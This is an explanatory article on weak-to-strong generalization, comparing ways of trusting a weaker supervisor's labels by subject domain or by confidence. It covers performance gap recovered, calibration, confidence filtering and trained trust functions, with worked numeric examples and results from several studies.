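# Trusting a supervisor's labels selectively, by domain or by confidence

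## Supervisors that are reliable on some questions and not on others

Many machine-learning systems learn from labels, which are answers attached to example questions, such as "this email is spam", "this proof is valid" or "this reply is better than that one". The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. Developers could long assume that the supervisor knew the task better than the student, but that assumption is becoming less safe as AI models overtake people at more kinds of work. Where it fails, the developer has only weak labels, which come from a supervisor less capable than the student. Many of these labels are right and some are wrong, but nothing on any single label shows which it is.

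A supervisor who is weaker overall can still judge some questions well. A doctor who can't tell whether a model's tax advice is sound may still be able to check what it wrote about a drug interaction. Selective trust means using the supervisor's labels where they are probably right and handling the remaining questions another way. The developer can choose which labels to trust by domain (subject area) or by how confident the supervisor is on each question.

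### The weak-to-strong experiment

To test ideas like this, researchers need a case where the supervisor is weaker than the student but someone knows the correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2023) proposed using a small model in place of the human supervisor, and much later work has adopted this set-up.

The researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model (train it further) on correct labels for a task, which makes it the supervisor. The supervisor then labels new questions, and the researchers fine-tune a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure the ceiling, which is how well the larger model can do when the supervision has no errors.

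Students trained on a supervisor's labels nearly always did better than the supervisor on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues argue that the large student model already has most of the relevant ability from pretraining, so the labels only have to bring it out.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

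$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

All three quantities are test performances. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In one of the team's side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that correctly names the object in a photograph 56.6% of the time. A student built on a much newer vision model and trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%.

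PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling that the student recovers, so a higher PGR does not always mean higher accuracy. A less capable vision model trained on the same AlexNet labels had a lower accuracy of 60.7% but a higher PGR of about 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language datasets. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting preferences between chatbot replies, which is the task closest to how developers train assistants.

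### What an average hides

Each of these experiments describes the supervisor only by its average accuracy. That average doesn't show where the errors are, which matters most for selective trust.

Suppose a supervisor labels 6,000 biology questions with 90% accuracy and 4,000 law questions with 55% accuracy. It gets 5,400 biology labels and 2,200 law labels right, for an overall accuracy of 76%. Of the 2,400 wrong labels, 1,800 are in law. If the questions are yes-or-no, the law labels are barely better than random guessing.

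Suppose the developer now keeps the biology labels and discards the law labels. Coverage, the share of all questions whose labels are kept, is 60%. Retained accuracy, the share of kept labels that are correct, is 90%. Discarding 40% of the labels has cut the error rate from 24% to 10%.

Compare a supervisor that is 76% accurate in biology and 76% accurate in law. Its average is the same. Keeping only its biology labels again gives 60% coverage, but retained accuracy stays at 76%, so the developer has thrown away 4,000 labels for nothing. Selection by domain can only exploit differences between domains. (It might still be possible to select *within* each domain, if the supervisor is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones, but that requires a signal about individual questions.)

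Knowing a supervisor's accuracy in each domain is not quite enough, because students can learn very different things from equally accurate labels. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each dataset, with the same number of errors in each set. In some sets the errors were scattered at random, while in others they were concentrated on the longest questions or on questions that are easy for a well-trained strong model. The students' results varied widely. In a simpler experiment on science questions, students trained on randomly corrupted labels became far more accurate than the labels. When the errors followed a pattern that the students could reproduce exactly, the students hardly improved on their supervisor.

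Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for students that are linear in their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network. In their small example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can represent only some patterns, so training filters out the supervisors' largest error if it lies outside those patterns, and the student learns it if it lies inside. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives experimental support for the general idea that the pairing of supervisor and student matters. It reports that the similarity between the two strongly predicts how much the student gains.

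This means the 55% figure doesn't fully describe the law labels. If the errors are random, a student with enough data could average them out and still learn some law. But if they come from one consistent misreading of a statute, the student may well learn that misreading.

### Why a smaller model is a poor stand-in for a person

A human overseer and the small model in the standard experiment seem to resemble different supervisors, one uneven and the other flat. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about selective trust from that experiment.

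A small model's accuracy varies by domain, but the domains where it is less accurate tend to be hard for large models too. A small model rarely performs about as well as a larger one in one subject while falling far behind it in others. The models in the experiments of Burns and colleagues shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so the supervisor was close to being a smaller copy of the student.

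Broader evidence on AI models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses models' scores on many standard tests and finds that a single dimension of general capability accounts for about half of the variance. In a companion analysis by Epoch AI, the median correlation is 0.68 between tests from different categories and 0.79 between tests in the same category. A model that is worse at mathematics is usually also worse at programming. On a smaller second dimension, of borderline significance, Anthropic's Claude models stand out as good at long computer tasks relative to vision and mathematics. Developers with different priorities can therefore produce models with somewhat different strengths, but such differences are less likely within one family of models.

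*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared a very small and a large version of the language model BERT question by question. The comparison required training 50 copies of each size, because two copies that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning disagree on about 8% of questions. After accounting for this noise, the large version was worse on at least 1 to 4% of questions, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the 4% figure, its overall advantage was 10 points. Some of the questions on which it did worse had wrong or debatable reference answers. These models are old and tiny by current standards, and the figures are lower bounds, but "nearly uniformly weaker" seems a fair description of the small version.

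People's accuracy is more uneven across subjects. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The participants' majority answer was right on 12.5% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on 83.3% of questions from Hidden Agenda, a test of spotting deception. Part of that spread comes from difficulty, since the model also got only 19.3% of the exam questions right. The gap between people and the model is a better measure of the unevenness. The model led by 31.9 points on BIG-Bench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, and by 23.9 on graduate-level science, but trailed by 1.7 points on Hidden Agenda.

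That last result is weak evidence, because the test portion of Hidden Agenda had only 60 questions, so 1.7 points is one question. The study suggests that the human disadvantage ranges from large to roughly zero, which is enough variation that selecting by domain could help, but it doesn't show people clearly ahead in any domain. Across all the datasets, the model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, and some of those must be lucky guesses. However, Xu and colleagues recruited lay participants. A developer would want specialists answering questions in their own field, and their performance would presumably be much more uneven across domains.

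In the position paper *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and Rader (2026) argue that people keep decisive advantages in areas such as long-horizon reliability, genuinely novel problems and knowing what they do not know. Any such list can go out of date as AI changes, so it seems safer to rely on AI's abilities being uneven than on any particular entry.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that small models may make different errors from people, and they named two more specific differences. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, which makes human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. When the team made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each question, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Second, their strong models had seen human-level work on many of these tasks during pretraining, which may have made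 the ability unusually easy to bring out. Neither difference concerns how much a supervisor's reliability varies between questions. If a supervisor is almost equally reliable in every domain, a test of selecting its labels by domain will tend to show that selection is useless. That result will be correct for the supervisor tested but a bad guide to human supervisors.

### Four things to do with a doubtful label

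Once a developer doubts a label, dropping it is only one of the options.

The example dropped the supervisor's labels on law. *Trust Functions* (2026) also drops labels, using a trained predictor of which ones are correct to select a high-trust subset for the student. Burns and colleagues had already tried a cruder version that kept only the supervisor's most confident labels.

Down-weighting a label keeps it but reduces its influence on training. On yes-or-no questions, biology labels are 40 percentage points more accurate than a coin flip and law labels are 5 points more accurate, so one simple rule would give each law label an eighth of the weight of a biology label.

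Sending the question to another supervisor makes sense if that supervisor is better at law. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a softer form of this, in which the student learns during training which of several weak models to rely on. It does so because supervisors get worse on data unlike their training data, in some cases so much worse that the student performed worse than its own supervisor.

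*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) replaces the weak label by training the student on its own answer when a trained classifier predicts that the student can already answer the question correctly. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues blends the weak label with the student's own prediction to form the training target.

The table applies each response to the law questions. The second supervisor's 85% and the student's 70% are invented for illustration.

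| Treatment of the 4,000 law labels | Labels used | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10,000 | 76% |
| Drop them | 6,000 | 90% |
| Count each at one eighth | 10,000 | 87.3% (by weight) |
| Use a second supervisor, 85% accurate in law | 10,000 | 88% |
| Use the student's answers, 70% accurate in law | 10,000 | 82% |

Dropping the law labels scores highest only because its 90% covers biology alone, and the student gets no training in law. The 82% for replacing those labels with the student's own answers also makes that option look better than it is, because the answers contain no law that the student could not already produce. Replacement mainly prevents worse labels from lowering the student's accuracy. This problem arose in *Great Models Think Alike*, which excluded some supervisors that were less accurate than the student was before training, because training on their labels made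 the student less accurate.

### Where the supervisor is reliable, and where someone trusts it

The competence region is the set of questions on which the supervisor is reliable by the developer's standard, such as 80% accuracy. The trusted region is the set of questions on which the developer's method uses the supervisor's label. The developer chooses the trusted region and may choose badly, so it can differ from the competence region, which is a fact about the supervisor.

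Suppose the law questions include 500 on contracts, where the supervisor is right 90% of the time, and it is right on half of the other 3,500. The law total is still 2,200 correct, or 55%. Contract law is inside the competence region, but a developer who sorts only into "biology" and "law" will leave it out. Including it would raise coverage from 60% to 65% and leave retained accuracy at 90%. The supervisor could just as easily do very poorly on one part of biology, and the domain average would hide it.

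A developer who trusts a supervisor's labels only in some region can still trust wrong labels and discard right ones. Keeping only biology means trusting 600 wrong labels and discarding 2,200 right ones. Neither count would fall to zero even if the trusted region matched the competence region perfectly, because a supervisor that is right 90% of the time in that region is still wrong on 10% of the questions there, and it gets some questions outside the region right. A developer who trusts every label accepts all 2,400 wrong ones, while one who trusts none discards all 7,600 right ones.

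Whether it is worse to keep wrong labels or discard right ones depends on the case. Wrong labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern that the student can learn. Discarding right labels matters little if plenty of similar ones remain, but a great deal if they were the only guidance on some subject. The developer can measure coverage by counting labels, but measuring retained accuracy requires answers known to be correct, which are scarce when the supervisor is weaker than the student. With weak labels alone, the developer in the example could calculate the 60% coverage but not the 90% accuracy.

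## Keeping the labels the supervisor is confident about

The easiest way to estimate which of a supervisor's labels are right is to use its confidence, which it can supply along with each label. The developer keeps the labels with confidence above a chosen cut-off and drops the rest, without needing any answers known to be correct. Whether the student benefits depends on how many labels are left, which questions were dropped and which wrong labels remain.

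### Where a confidence number comes from

A language model gives a probability to each possible answer, and the probability of the answer it chose can serve as its confidence. If a supervisor model gives "valid" a probability of 0.9 and "invalid" 0.1, its label is "valid" with 90% confidence. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they are long, so researchers average the probability over the words. A human supervisor can't supply this kind of number.

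A developer can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see how much the answers vary. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, drew ten answers to each maths problem and used the share that agreed with the most common answer. Entropy is a finer measure of the same variation:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

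Here $p_k$ is the share of the answers that equal the $k$-th distinct answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. If five answers agree and the other five agree on a different answer, the entropy is 0.69. If five agree and the other five are all different, it is 1.50. The most common answer has a 50% share in both of the last two cases, but the entropy is higher when the supervisor's other answers are scattered than when they agree.

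Rephrasing a question can reveal inconsistency that repeating it would miss. A model that tends to pick option A whatever it says will look consistent if the developer repeats the same prompt, but its answer will change when the developer shuffles the options. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o reword maths problems, then computed the entropy of the supervisor's answers across the versions.

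Finally, the developer can ask the supervisor how sure it is. This works for people as well as models and takes one question, but it relies on the supervisor's ability to judge its own accuracy.

All four measures show how confident the supervisor is in an answer, but a supervisor that has misread a statute may be completely confident in a wrong answer.

### Calibration and ranking

A supervisor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, the developer sorts labels into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

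$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of labels and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. Suppose 600 labels have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, while another 400 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 50%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

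A supervisor's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for filtering its labels. The supervisor in the biology and law example is right 76% of the time. If it reported 76% confidence on every question, its ECE would be zero, but no cut-off could separate its right labels from its wrong ones. If it instead reported 99% on every question it got right and 98% on every question it got wrong, its calibration would be terrible, with an ECE of about 23 points. Yet a developer who kept only the labels reported at 99% would keep every right label and no wrong one.

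Filtering by confidence works only if right labels tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than ranking the labels at random, and an AUC of 1 means that every right label scores higher than every wrong one. The supervisor that reports 76% confidence on every label has an AUC of 0.5, and the one that reports 99% on right labels and 98% on wrong ones has an AUC of 1.

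Calibration is still useful because it lets the developer predict the accuracy of the retained labels without checking them. If a supervisor is calibrated, at least 90% of the labels above a 90% confidence cut-off are right. But the developer needs checked labels to find out whether the supervisor is calibrated.

### A calibrated supervisor whose confidence didn't help

Burns and colleagues tried the simplest form of confidence filtering. In each class, they kept only the 5% to 20% of labels on which the weak model was most confident, so for a yes-or-no task they kept its most confident yeses and noes. They found the weak labels to be "typically well-calibrated", but filtering helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, and stopped being useful once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. This held for both language tasks and chess puzzles. The experiments were preliminary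 and not carefully tuned, so they are weak evidence against filtering in general, but they show that calibrated confidence is not enough to make a filter worthwhile.

Burns and colleagues did not establish why. The filter discarded 80% to 95% of the training data, and it had more room to improve label accuracy when the labels were 60% accurate than when they were 80% accurate. Somewhere in between, the gain in accuracy probably stopped making up for the lost data, though the experiment didn't test this separately.

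Another possible explanation is that the unfiltered baseline already used the supervisor's confidence. On the language tasks, the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities rather than on yes-or-no answers. With the usual training loss, a label of 0.95 exerts a pull of 0.45 on a student that starts at 0.5, while a label of 0.55 exerts a pull of only 0.05. Doubtful labels therefore had little influence even without filtering. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chess labels were single moves with no probabilities, and filtering did no better there.

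The labels that are kept may also belong to questions that are too easy. In a separate experiment on the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used only correct labels, held the number of training examples fixed and varied the maximum difficulty. Allowing harder examples generally made the student more accurate, so losing hard questions reduces accuracy even when every label is correct. The largest models, however, often did well after training on easy questions alone. This effect may explain the result of the filtering test, but that remains a conjecture.

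A medical-imaging experiment in *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) gives direct evidence on the trade-off between label quantity and accuracy. The weak labels came from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to descriptions, and the student was a conventional image classifier that also had a few checked labels. The confidence filter kept about 51% of the images and raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. For every 1,000 images, it discarded about 190 wrong labels and 300 right ones.

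With 20 or fewer checked labels, the filter slightly lowered the student's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the two kinds of image, by 0.005 to 0.007. With 50 or more, the filter raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. The paper's explanation is that a student with very few checked labels is mainly limited by a shortage of data, so even noisy labels help, but once it has enough checked labels, the systematic mistakes in the weak labels become the larger problem. Averaging results over both cases could easily make filtering appear to have no effect.

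### Keeping the more consistent half

Guo and Yang used a much milder filter. They asked the supervisor several versions of each question, computed the entropy of its answers and kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. They tested the filter with four pairs of models from the Llama and Mistral families on four datasets: HellaSwag (everyday common sense), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), a set of moral judgements from the ETHICS collection, and GSM8K (school maths problems). On all four datasets, the supervisor's accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose.

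Each question that survived came with several versions, which enlarged the filtered training set. For a fair comparison, Guo and Yang also trained students on a sample of it the same size as the original dataset. Those students beat the students trained on unfiltered labels in 14 of the 16 combinations of models and dataset, tied in one and lost in one.

Most of the benefit came from the moral judgements dataset, where students trained on unfiltered labels scored between 60.5% and 73.4%, well below their own supervisors. Filtering raised their scores to between 80.4% and 82.9%. On the other three datasets, the size-matched difference ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 5.5, and it was under one point in 8 of the 12 cases. So the filter prevented a bad failure but helped much less where ordinary training already worked. It could also reduce accuracy, which fell from 50.9% to 45.8%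 when Guo and Yang used all versions of the surviving questions to train a Mistral student on MMLU.

Their other method drops nothing and gives each answer a weight according to how often the supervisor repeated it:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{p_k/0.2}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/0.2}}$$

If four of five versions give one answer and the fifth gives another, the common answer gets a weight of 0.95 and the other gets 0.05. In the size-matched comparisons, weighting beat filtering on MMLU for all four pairs of models, while filtering beat weighting on the moral judgements for all four. Guo and Yang did not test why, but filtering may do worse on MMLU because the benchmark covers so many subjects that dropping half of the questions removes most of the student's examples in some of them.

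Their main results also don't show how much of the improvement comes from selection. Both methods train on reworded or reshuffled questions, which alone may help a student, and there is no comparison with a student trained on those questions without a filter or weights.

### How a strict cut-off removes the hard questions

Shi and colleagues varied the cut-off over a wide range and found that filtering first helps and then hurts. Their supervisors were small chat models from the Llama 3 and DeepSeek families, and the students were much larger base models from the same families. They kept a maths problem only if at least a given share of the supervisor's ten answers agreed, and trained the student on the most common answer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

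| Training labels | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Supervisor's own accuracy) | 74.8 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 11.4 |
| All weak labels | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| At least 30% agreement | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| At least 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| At least 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| At least 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
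| 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | not given |
| Correct labels | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |

Stricter cut-offs always made the labels more accurate, but not always the student. The Llama 3 student on MATH gained 7 points at a 70% cut-off. At a 100% cut-off, it scored 22.6%, below its supervisor's accuracy, even though it trained on the most accurate labels.

As the confidence cut-off rose, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems in the training set fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. A supervisor's answers tend to agree with each other on easy problems and common topics, so a confidence filter also selects by difficulty and domain, even if the developer doesn't intend it to.

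The best cut-off was 70% in three of the four columns and 30% in the fourth, where a 70% cut-off did slightly worse than no filter. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to choose the cut-off. Their headline figures use whichever one scored best on the test questions, which a developer without correct answers couldn't determine. Some of the gain probably comes from voting rather than filtering, since the most common of ten answers is usually more accurate than a single one. The best Llama 3 student's 1.2-point lead over the student trained on correct labels is only six of the MATH test's 500 problems, which is well within chance, though the collapse at 100% is too large to be explained by chance.

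To recover the hard questions, Shi and colleagues added a second stage. The student from the first stage, now better than its supervisor, answers each discarded problem several times. The researchers keep its consistent answers, add them to the first training set, and train a fresh copy of the large model on the combination. When they added all of the student's answers on GSM8K without filtering for consistency, accuracy fell or stayed the same for every first-stage cut-off they tried.

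For Llama 3, the second stage raises the best result slightly, from 80.3% to 81.5% on GSM8K and from 34.4% to 35.2% on MATH. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. That holds for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where all 16 combinations of cut-offs beat the first stage alone, but on MATH only 4 of 15 did. This is disappointing because MATH has more hard problems to recover. A likely reason is that the student still gets most of them wrong, and some of the answers it gives consistently are mistakes.

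The same research group also tried the method on a set of science questions where the supervisor was already 83.8% accurate. The first stage added 0.4 to 0.8 points and the second another 0.2 to 0.3. These small gains fit Burns and colleagues' finding that filtering helps little once the labels are fairly good.

### Newer tests that disagree

The most favourable recent result is for preference labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained very small language models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They measured a model's confidence by the gap between its scores for the two replies. Larger models trained on the most confident 30% of these labels did better than models trained on all of them or on the human labels.

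They then weighted each label by the small model's confidence. If the model gives its preferred reply a probability of $p$, the label has a weight of $2p - 1$, so a label at 95% has a weight of 0.9 and a label at 55% has a weight of 0.1. The same rule gave each law label an eighth of the weight of a biology label, but here it is applied to each label separately. When the small model was trained on human labels for only 20% of the data, the weighted method outperformed ordinary training on all of the human labels.

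Beating human labels is less surprising here than it would be on maths problems, because human preferences are noisy and a model learns little from two replies that are almost equally good. Each result comes from a single training run. The judge was another AI model trained to score replies, and it may favour whatever stands out in the clearest pairs. Afzali and colleagues call their weight "well-calibrated", but the formula only guarantees that it lies between 0 and 1.

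*Trust Functions* reported much weaker results when it used plain confidence as a baseline. In general knowledge, students trained on labels selected by probability scored within half a point of students trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels. In maths, selecting labels by stated confidence did slightly worse than choosing them at random.

These experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to any single difference. Still, the large gains mostly come from cases where the unfiltered labels were poor or ordinary training had gone wrong, and where the developer kept a sizeable share of the data. The experiments provide little support for a strict cut-off on labels that are already decent.

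### Errors that survive the cut-off

The supervisor in the earlier example labels 6,000 biology questions and 4,000 law questions. Suppose the developer now keeps every label the supervisor gives with at least 90% confidence, in either subject.

| | Labels kept | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 | 95% |
| Law | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Both | 5,000 | 4,400 | 600 | 88% |

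The confidence cut-off raises label accuracy from 76% to 88%, but law supplies a fifth of the retained labels and two thirds of the errors. Keeping all of the biology labels and none of the law labels would also have left 600 wrong labels, all in biology, and 1,000 more labels in total. The cut-off adds 600 correct law labels, along with 400 wrong ones that the supervisor was sure of.

How much damage those 400 do depends on how they are arranged. Suppose the 1,000 law labels cover ten topics with 100 questions each, and that each topic turns on one legal rule. If the errors are scattered at random, about 60 labels in each topic point to the right rule and 40 don't. A student that learns whichever rule most of the labels support has only about a 2% chance of being misled on any given topic, so it ends up knowing nearly all of the law. If the supervisor has instead misunderstood four of the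 topics completely, all 400 errors fall there, and no label in those topics contradicts the wrong rule. The student learns four wrong rules and gets 40% of law questions wrong. The labels are 60% accurate in both cases. (Real students and real errors will fall somewhere in between.)

Confidence filtering tends to leave a higher proportion of harmful errors among the labels it keeps. A consistency filter removes errors that vary with the wording of the question, because they make the supervisor's answers disagree, but it keeps errors that come from a fixed misunderstanding, because they recur every time. The errors it removes best are therefore ones that a student with enough data could have averaged out anyway.

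Burns and colleagues ran another version of their science-question experiment that supports the part of this argument about the student. They took the labels whose errors the student could reproduce exactly and flipped some of them at random. A student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the labels had been before the flips. It had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones, even though no filter had removed any labels. In the language tasks, students also learned errors concentrated on the longest questions much faster than they learned the errors of an ordinary weak model.

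None of these studies directly measured whether confidence filters leave behind a larger share of systematic errors. That is an inference, though it follows closely from how consistency filters work, and it would help explain why filtering did so little for Burns and colleagues. Weighting labels by confidence doesn't avoid the problem either. Under the $2p - 1$ rule, a wrong label at 95% confidence counts nine times as much as one at 55%.

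The usual check for overconfidence can miss this. Suppose the 5,000 labels above the cut-off have an average confidence of 93% in each subject. Together they are 88% accurate, a gap of 5 points that most developers would accept. But the supervisor is underconfident by 2 points in biology and overconfident by 33 in law. Pooling the subjects hides the failure in law because most of the labels are in biology. Computing the ECE separately for each subject would reveal it, but this requires some checked labels in law.

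## Predicting which labels are right from a set of checked answers

Checked labels show which of a supervisor's answers were right. A developer can use them to detect overconfidence in the supervisor, and also to train a second model that predicts whether unchecked answers are right. Arda Uzunoğlu, Alvin Zhang and Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University call this second model a trust function, and in *Trust Functions* they test it on general knowledge, mathematics and chess.

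### Reading the supervisor's internal state

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities of the next word. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take the last-layer hidden state at the end of the supervisor's answer. By then the model has processed the question, any reasoning and the answer, so this hidden state may contain signs of a mistake that the answer's probability doesn't show.

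The method has four steps:

1. The supervisor answers every question in a dataset with checked labels. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong and save its hidden state.
2. They train a small neural network to predict the mark from the hidden state. The network's output is a reliability score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the answer is right.
3. The supervisor labels a second dataset, and the network scores each label.
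4. The researchers keep the labels with the highest scores and train the student on them.

In the second step, the network's penalty for each answer is

$$-z \ln t - (1-z)\ln(1-t)$$

where $t$ is the score and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, while a wrong answer with the same score costs 2.30. (In practice, the researchers also adjust the weight of right and wrong answers when one kind is much more common.) *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a similar classifier, but to predict what the student knows.

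Most of the useful information appears only once the supervisor has answered. In a side experiment on chess puzzles, a trust function that read the hidden state at the end of the answer had an AUC of 0.96, so it nearly always scored a right answer above a wrong one. Reading the state at the end of the question gave an AUC of 0.74. The AUC also rose with the number of checked puzzles, from 0.76 with 100 to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

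### General knowledge

For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU and used it to score labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. Four cover science (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ) and one covers everyday social situations (SocialIQA). The supervisors were the smallest models in two families, OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the students came from the same families. Each student trained on at most 2,000 labels per dataset.

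The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. The OLMo2 supervisor scored 43.1% and the Qwen3 supervisor 52.6%. For the "most confident" column, the researchers first showed the supervisor five solved examples, then kept the labels to which it gave the highest probability.

| Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Most confident | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
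| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Students trained on the selected labels were never more than 0.6 points behind students trained on correct labels, and they were ahead in three of the eight rows. The difference was statistically significant in only three rows, once in favour of the trust function and twice against it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this "near-lossless".

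However, the trust function was suspiciously good on three of the five new datasets. For the Qwen3 supervisor, its AUC was between 0.997 and 1.000 on OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Its average AUC across the five was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for trust functions that the researchers trained and tested within each dataset. They attribute this mainly to the size of the MMLU training set, about 100,000 questions.

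Overlap between the datasets is another possible explanation, and probably a better one. MMLU itself has about 16,000 exam questions, but it comes with a training file of about 100,000 questions drawn from other collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that file, the trust function's training data included many of the questions it later scored, along with whether the supervisor had answered them correctly.

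SciQ and SocialIQA would then be the fairer test. Averaged over all eight students and these two datasets, the trust function beat random weak labels by 1.3 points and the most confident labels by 0.2. It was still only 0.1 points behind correct labels, but random weak labels were only 1.4 points behind correct labels, so any method had little room to improve on them.

Selection improved the OLMo2-13B student's average accuracy by 6.2 points over random weak labels, but about four fifths of that gain came from OpenBookQA. There, random weak labels reduced the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, and selected labels raised it to 78.8%. This shows how much a nearly perfect filter can help when weak labels reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that a developer could build a filter that good for new questions.

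### Recovery is a different measure from PGR

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report their results as "recovery", which looks like PGR but has a different starting point:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{untrained student}}$$

PGR subtracts the supervisor's accuracy instead. The two can differ enormously, as they do for the OLMo2-13B student, whose supervisor scored 43.1%:

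| Training labels | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

This student was already far more accurate than its supervisor before training, so its PGR was 81% with no labels. Training on random weak labels added 0.9 points of a possible 7.4, a recovery of 12%. That figure describes the labels' contribution well, whereas the final PGR of 83% mostly reflects what the student could already do.

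Recovery is sometimes a more lenient measure than PGR. In the chess experiments, every student scored zero before training because the untrained models often failed to write a valid move. Recovery there includes gains from learning how to write an answer as well as from learning how to find a good one. The OLMo2-13B chess student had a recovery of 76% but a PGR of only 50%. A recovery figure from *Trust Functions* therefore can't be compared directly with a PGR from Burns and colleagues.

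### Mathematics

For mathematics, the researchers trained the trust function on MATH, the competition problems that Shi and colleagues used, and applied it to the harder Omni-MATH. They trained the student models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model's own solution when its final answer matched the label, and tested them on AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

The supervisor, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 4.3% of the AIME problems. The student, Qwen3-4B, solved 10.9% before training, 19.6% after training on unfiltered weak labels, 22.0% when the trust function filtered those labels, and 22.9% after training on correct labels. In three experiments with Qwen3-8B as the student, training on unfiltered labels added 7 to 8 points, and the trust function added only another 0.6 or 0.7.

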